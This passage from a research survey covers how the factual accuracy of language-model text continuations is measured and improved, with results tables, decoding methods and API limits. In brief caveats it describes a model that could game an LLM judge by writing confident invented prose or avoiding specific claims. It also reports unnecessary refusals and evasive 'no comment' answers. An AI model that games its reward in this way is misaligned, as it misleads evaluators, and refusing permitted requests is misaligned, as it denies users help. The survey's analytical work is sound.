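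A retrieved document could still help without containing the fact, for example by making the name of a related office more probable. Replacing it with a document on the same subject that omits the fact would test this. FACTOR may also overstate how much retrieval helps, because most of each query comes from a published article. When a model writes freely, the query soon consists of the model's own words, and an early mistake can make the search return the wrong documents.

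### Training on Wikipedia sentences

Lee and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on more Wikipedia text, but this did not reduce its errors about subjects in Wikipedia. With factual-nucleus sampling, the named-entity error rose from 42.1% to 42.7% and the entailment ratio fell from 10.1% to 7.1%.

Lee and colleagues suspected that the usual way of preparing training text contributed to factual errors. Developers cut long articles into chunks, so a model may read "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois from 2005 to 2008" in a chunk that never names Barack Obama. The model could then link the fact to someone else who appears in similar contexts. To prevent this, they put the article's title, which they call a topic prefix, in front of every sentence.

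Their other change concerns the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. Normally every token in a sentence contributes. The *sentence-completion loss* counts only the tokens from a chosen position k onwards:

loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for i ≥ k

The model still reads the first part of the sentence but is not trained to predict it. In the Donne sentence, if k is halfway through, the loss covers the office, the countries and the year but not "After completing his term". Lee and colleagues also tried a random position and one based on the sentence's grammar. The halfway point worked about as well, so they recommend it as the simplest.

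These are the results for true prefixes. "Both changes" means topic prefixes with the loss starting halfway.

| Model and training | Decoding | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, original | Nucleus | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 1.3 billion, both changes | Nucleus | 31.6% | 7.6% | 0.81 | 1.4% |
| 1.3 billion, original | Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
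| 1.3 billion, plain Wikipedia | Factual-nucleus | 42.7% | 7.1% | 0.51 | 7.2% |
| 1.3 billion, topic prefixes | Factual-nucleus | 27.6% | 8.7% | 0.43 | 8.0% |
| 1.3 billion, both changes | Factual-nucleus | 23.6% | 17.4% | 0.38 | 14.4% |
| 530 billion, original | Nucleus | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 530 billion, both changes | Nucleus | 18.3% | 19.3% | 0.68 | 0.1% |
| 530 billion, both changes | Factual-nucleus | 14.5% | 25.5% | 0.33 | 0.2% |

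The run on plain Wikipedia serves as a control, because FactualityPrompts checks continuations against Wikipedia and a model might improve just from having seen more of it. Training on the same text without the two changes brought no improvement, so exposure alone can't explain the drop from 42.1% to 23.6%. The experiment does not show whether the benefit extends to facts outside Wikipedia.

Topic prefixes alone cut the named-entity error by more than a third but slightly lowered the entailment ratio. The model may have learned to write the subject's name more often. In the earlier example of the botanist Mary Holt, a continuation that mentions only Leeds and Kenya and otherwise says "she" has an error of 50%, because the article omits Leeds. Replacing "she" with "Holt" reduces the error to 33% without adding information. The entailment ratio rose clearly only with the sentence-completion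 loss, which does not reward predicting a title at the front of a sentence. This makes the result for the two methods together more convincing than the result for topic prefixes alone.

### Rewarding accurate continuations

Lee and colleagues changed how a model learns to predict existing text. Tan and colleagues had a model write its own continuations during training and rewarded the better ones. They started from a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had completed ordinary pretraining.

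For each prefix, the model writes 16 continuations of 128 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge described in the previous section, gives each one a factuality reward of 1, 0.5 or 0. It also compares the continuations in pairs for coherence and general quality, and each one's average result is added to its reward. The training method, online DPO, then makes the highest-scoring continuation more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. Training runs for 2,000 steps.

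A second copy of the model trained further on the same collection of text by ordinary next-token prediction.

| Test | How it is scored | Original model | Ordinary further training | Rewarded training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations of held-out text | Judge, with the human text as reference | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore biographies | Judge, in pairs | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval dialogue | Judge | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
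| HaluEval questions | Judge | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval summaries | Judge | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | Token probabilities | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | Token probabilities | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
| Weighted average | | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

The averages are hard to interpret as levels of accuracy. On the biographies, and apparently on HaluEval too, the judge compares each answer with the original model's, so a score of 50 means a tie. If the continuation score averages the labels as the reward does, 63.5 could mean that 63.5% of texts had no hallucination and the rest had definite ones, or that 27% had none and 73% had possible ones.

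GPT-OSS-120B also provided both the reward and most of the final scores, with the same instructions for judging continuations in both roles. Any kind of error it misses therefore affects both. If it tends to accept invented details in confident prose, training will encourage such prose and the evaluation will count it as an improvement. The judge does not penalise plausible off-topic text, so a model could also score better by avoiding specific claims.

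*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) shows that the choice of judge can change whether a method appears to improve truthfulness. A chat model answered all 817 TruthfulQA questions, then criticised and revised its answers. The share of answers rated both truthful and informative rose by 3.1 percentage points with a Llama judge and 2.7 with a Qwen judge, but fell by 3.9 points when GPT-6 Astra judged the same answers.

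Some of the results from Tan and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't rely on the judge. The two TruthfulQA scores, which are computed from the model's probabilities, rose by 5.3 and 6.6 points. The average on eight standard tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 47.6 to 50.5. These gains are much smaller than the 27-point gain on continuations, and the tests measure different abilities.

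A separate experiment, which rewarded quality instead of factuality, suggests how well gains carry over to another judge. Tan and colleagues trained one model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and another with a small Llama judge, then had GPT-OSS-120B compare both with the original model. The first won 84.3% of comparisons and the second 72.1%, so most of the improvement remained when the training judge differed from the evaluating judge. The first model may have won more often because the same judge trained and evaluated it, or because GPT-OSS-120B is a better judge to train with. For factuality, the most direct check would be to have a different model, or people, rescore the same continuations.

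The original model may also be a weak baseline, because all models generated their test continuations with greedy decoding. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, a third of the greedy continuations from a model of similar size ended in repetition. Part of the gain in judged quality could come from less repetition.

### More accurate or just duller?

A method can reduce errors by making a model repeat itself, avoid specifics or write very little, as FAITH did in the tests by Amatya and colleagues.

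Lee and colleagues tested part of this objection by checking whether ordinary nucleus sampling does just as well when its threshold is lowered to reduce randomness. They ran it with six thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.3 and compared it with five settings of factual-nucleus sampling. Factual-nucleus sampling always had lower named-entity error at the same level of diversity, and also at the same level of repetition. The error therefore depends on where the randomness falls in a sentence as well as how much of it there is.

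Their training changes also cut the smaller model's error by 20.8 points with ordinary nucleus sampling, while diversity fell only from 0.88 to 0.81 and repetition stayed below 2%. The extra gain from combining this training with factual-nucleus sampling is less clear, because repetition rose from 7.1% to 14.4%.

The largest model hardly repeated itself after training, but its ten continuations of a prefix became much more alike. Training reduced diversity from 0.90 to 0.68, and factual-nucleus sampling reduced it further to 0.33 while raising accuracy by another 3.8 points. The gain in accuracy may justify the loss of diversity in an encyclopedia entry, since there is a limited number of true things to write about a minor actor, but it would not in fiction.

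This objection does not apply to FACTOR, because its completions are fixed and a model cannot raise its score by writing shorter or vaguer sentences. DoLa's gains there must have another cause. In free generation, Chuang and colleagues noticed that DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, and added a repetition penalty.

DoLa made models less evasive in their written answers to TruthfulQA. LLaMA-33B declined to comment on 38.1% of questions with ordinary decoding and 8.2% with DoLa. Its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, because declining counts as truthful, but its share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. Most of that gain probably came from answering more questions, since truthful answers did not become more common overall.

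Sun examined the same effect in a small trained add-on that adjusts a chat model's token probabilities. On 200 questions, it lengthened the average answer from 31 to 55 tokens and reduced the use of "I have no comment" from 7.5% to 1.0%. The add-on scored 0.5 points above greedy decoding on all 200 questions, but 2.7 points below it on the 185 where greedy decoding had not used that phrase. Both differences could be due to chance. Sun also found that sampling with a little randomness scored 2 points above greedy decoding on 100 questions, while the best of seven DoLa settings scored 1 point below it on 200. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but they show little sign of the 12 to 17 point gain from DoLa that Chuang and colleagues reported for the first LLaMA models on TruthfulQA.

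## Applying the tests to chat models

Most of these experiments required full access to the model, so that researchers could read every token probability, choose the decoding method and have the model continue any text. The leading models of late 2026 are chat models that outsiders use through the developer's API, which offers few of these controls.

The format also causes a problem. A base model given half a paragraph writes more of it, but a chat model receives the same text as a message from a user, and its training makes a reply more likely. It may summarise the text, comment on it, correct it or ask what the user wants. These replies can be accurate, but they don't continue the text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and as inclined to use lists and tables.

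### Raw prefix or instruction

With an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can leave out the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. The chat model then continues the raw prefix much as a base model would. This keeps the test close to the original design, but people don't normally use the chat model in this format.

Researchers need to give a closed model an instruction to continue a text. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) contains three prompts for having a chat model continue a Wikipedia paragraph. The paper studies how well software detects machine-written text, but its prompts would also suit a factuality test. Each includes the article title, the section title, the first half of the paragraph, a word limit and an instruction to return only the continuation.

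| Instruction | Additional material | What a factuality test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | None | Accuracy on facts the model chooses |
| Key points | Up to ten questions about the original completion | Accuracy on facts the researcher chooses |
| Key points and context | The same questions, with web passages retrieved for each | Mostly the use of supplied documents |

Suppose the first half of a paragraph ends with Donne's appointment to the Cook Islands. With the bare request, the model can write about any part of his life. Adding a key point such as "When did Donne become Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu?" makes a neutral continuation much less likely, but it also reveals the office, so the model only has to recall the year. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the human paragraph, so they contain information that the prefix lacks.

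Quaremba and colleagues tested the instructions with GPT-4o mini on a sample of 270 English paragraphs. These are the scores for the bare request and the fullest instruction, on scales where 1 is the maximum:

| Similarity to the original completion | Bare request | Key points and context |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| BERTScore (similarity in meaning) | 0.76 | 0.89 |
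| QAFactEval (same answers to questions) | 0.03 | 0.42 |

All four measures compare the continuation with the human text, so a true sentence about something else scores badly. A QAFactEval score of 0.03 therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the model's statements were false. The increase shows how strongly the extra material steers the model towards the human text.

The bare request is the closest of the three to a classic continuation test. Unlike the bare request, the fullest instruction mentions factual accuracy, so if it produced fewer false statements, the wording might be part of the reason. A test that adds web passages should exclude the source article from the search, as Muhlgay and colleagues did.

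Instructions also change what a test with a false prefix measures. A chat model that receives "Modern Family is solely a Dutch television sitcom" as an ordinary message will probably correct it. If the model is told to return only a continuation, it can't correct the claim without breaking that instruction. A bad score could then be due more to following the instruction than to lacking the knowledge.

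### Which models FACTOR can score

FACTOR compares the log-probabilities of four sentences that the researcher supplies. According to *Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's API reference, the API returns log-probabilities only for output tokens, the tokens the model writes. It can also list up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position, but that is not enough to score a whole sentence supplied by the researcher. This limit applies to every model on the API, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

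Several OpenAI models don't return even these log-probabilities. Developers can request them only with reasoning turned off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the corresponding page for the Claude models, lists no option for log-probabilities.

The evidence on Google's models comes from users on its developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports getting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message stating that Gemini 3.1 Pro does not support them. One user there adds that the feature had stopped working on 2.5 as well. According to a third thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer API leaves out the setting. These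 posts do not cover Gemini 4.

| Model | Log-probabilities available | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | None | Free writing |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Free writing |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The model's own output, with reasoning off | Free writing |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None, according to users | Free writing |
| Open-weight models | Any text | FACTOR or free writing |

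FACTOR can still be used on a chat model if its weights are public. Quaremba and colleagues, for example, used Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version to calculate how predictable a given text was, as part of a detector. In the FACTOR results given earlier, LLaMA-2-7B-chat scored about one point higher on Wikipedia than its base version.

For a closed model, a researcher could show all four sentences and ask which is true, but that is a judgment test like UHGEval's choosing task. The researcher could instead fix the start of a sentence and sample the rest many times. If a model continues "he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in" with 1985 in 60 of 100 attempts and 1987 in 10, their probabilities are roughly 0.6 and 0.1 under those sampling settings. The first estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Sampling works for a changed year, but not for a rewritten clause that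 the model may never produce.

### Starting the model's reply

Sampling from a fixed start requires *prefilling*, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from the last word. Muhlgay and colleagues did the equivalent by giving base models each sentence up to the point where the altered version differed. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to developers, partly because it skips introductory remarks. In a continuation test, prefilling would have removed most of the need for an instruction.

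Anthropic has since removed prefilling from its newer models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that a prefilled request returns an error and recommends using instructions instead. The change began with Claude 4.6, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a software framework. Only a few older Anthropic models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, can still be used for tests that fix the start of the response.

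When a conversation ends with a partial reply and the model does not accept one, the Agno framework avoids an error by automatically adding a user message. The request then succeeds, but the model responds to that message instead of continuing the sentence. A continuation test run this way could mislead a researcher, because it would produce scores without any sign that the format had changed.

Newer APIs also restrict decoding. Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature and nucleus-sampling settings for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI requires the same whenever reasoning is on. So researchers can't repeat the comparison between greedy decoding and nucleus sampling on these models, or test factual-nucleus sampling.

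Claude Fable 5.2 may reason before it writes, and researchers can't switch this off. Reasoning tokens count towards the output limit, so a cap of 150 tokens, as in FactualityPrompts, could run out before the continuation begins. Putting a word limit in the instruction instead avoids this. The model can also check a date or drop a doubtful detail while reasoning, so its score can reflect that process as well as what it first recalls.

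### No place for "I do not know"

Encyclopedia writers do not admit in an article that they have forgotten a date. A base model that lacks a fact can write about something else, but it may do the same when it has learned the fact. The neutral continuations that Muhlgay and colleagues counted therefore reveal little about what the models did not know. FACTOR does not allow abstention, because one of the four sentences always ranks highest.

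A chat model can openly decline to give a fact, and existing scoring rules treat this inconsistently. The filter in FactualityPrompts would discard "I do not know what Donne did next" because the sentence contains "I". It would keep "Little is known about Donne's later career" because that sentence contains a name, and FactualityPrompts would probably then count the sentence as a failure because Wikipedia does not support it. The judge used by Tan and colleagues checks for false statements and would probably find none in either sentence.

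An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Two models each continue 100 prefixes, either stating one fact or declining each time. The first model always states a fact and is right 70 times. The second declines 50 times, and 45 of the 50 facts it states are true.

| Scoring rule | Bold model | Cautious model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts ÷ all prefixes | 70% | 45% | Bold |
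| True facts ÷ facts stated | 70% | 90% | Cautious |
| False facts ÷ all prefixes (lower is better) | 30% | 5% | Cautious |
| True facts − ½ × false facts | 55 | 42.5 | Bold |
| True facts − 2 × false facts | 10 | 35 | Cautious |

The last two rules subtract a penalty c for each false statement. The bold model scores 70 − 30c and the cautious one 45 − 5c, which are equal when c is 1. The bold model makes 50 more statements, 25 true and 25 false, so it should score higher only if a true statement does more good than a false one does harm. That weighting may be reasonable for a first draft that an editor will check, but hardly for a published encyclopedia.

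Refusals changed the ranking of models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which tested how often models invent software packages when they write code, with nearly 40,000 requests per model. Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it mentioned, 5.02%, compared with 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But it also had the smallest share of replies containing an invented package, 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the requests. If its refusals named no packages, about 3.1% of its other replies contained an invented one.

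Some refusals are unnecessary, and a rule that ignores refusals would hide this. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused unnecessarily in 25% of cases on FactBench, their set of 1,000 difficult user requests.

The recall scores described earlier penalise a model that writes too little, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a form of recall that also accounts for each fact's importance. A simpler step for a continuation test is to let the model abstain, for example by instructing it to write "[unknown]" in place of any detail it is unsure of. The study can then report the shares of true, false and missing details separately, so readers can apply their own penalty. This instruction would make some models more cautious, so all of them need the same wording.

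### Long-form factuality in 2026

Most recent work on chat models uses questions or instructions instead of prefixes. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) has a June benchmark catalogue that covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and includes three long-form tests: FActScore, with 500 items, and the two halves of LongFact, with 1,140 each. LongFact, the question set that came with SAFE, contains questions that require detailed answers about concepts or about particular people, places and events. The catalogue lists hallucination rates for all three tests, although the original measures were factual precision and F1@K.

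The results below come from 2026 studies, except for the news questions, which cover events from November and December 2025. Only Tan and colleagues ran a continuation test, and they used a small base model.

| Study | Models | Task | Type of test | Could the model search? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2, 1.4 billion parameters | Continue held-out text | Continuation | No | Judge's score of 36.6, or 63.5 after rewarded training |
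| Ryu and colleagues | Llama-3.1 and Mistral chat models | Write biographies | Instruction | No | FActScore of 47.1 and 47.0 with ordinary decoding |
| Amatya and colleagues (October) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Write biographies | Instruction | No | VeriScore precision of 35.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine models | Short answers about news | Question | No | 3.5% to 21.5% correct |
| Zhang and colleagues | A range of models and search systems | Short answers about news | Question | Yes | About 10% to 90% correct |

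The table has no long-form scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Llama 3.1 is a much older and weaker model, so its scores should not be used to estimate theirs. The results of the two biography studies can't be compared with each other either, because the studies used different checkers.

Model size can also affect results differently on instruction tests. Larger models in a family usually did better on FactualityPrompts and FACTOR, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did no better on FactBench than the version with 70 billion. They had selected requests that often led models to make factual errors, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary articles. Unlike a continuation test, *HalluHard* (2026) looks for hallucinations over several turns of conversation, where a model may build on its own earlier mistakes.

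Search can matter more than the choice of model. In their standard set-up, Zhang and colleagues allowed each model five searches and five page visits per question. They also tested commercial systems with built-in search, based on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Web search is also an optional tool for current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes it in its list of features. If search is on during a continuation test, the score measures how well the model finds and uses a source, so a researcher who wants to measure what the model has learned would have to turn search off.
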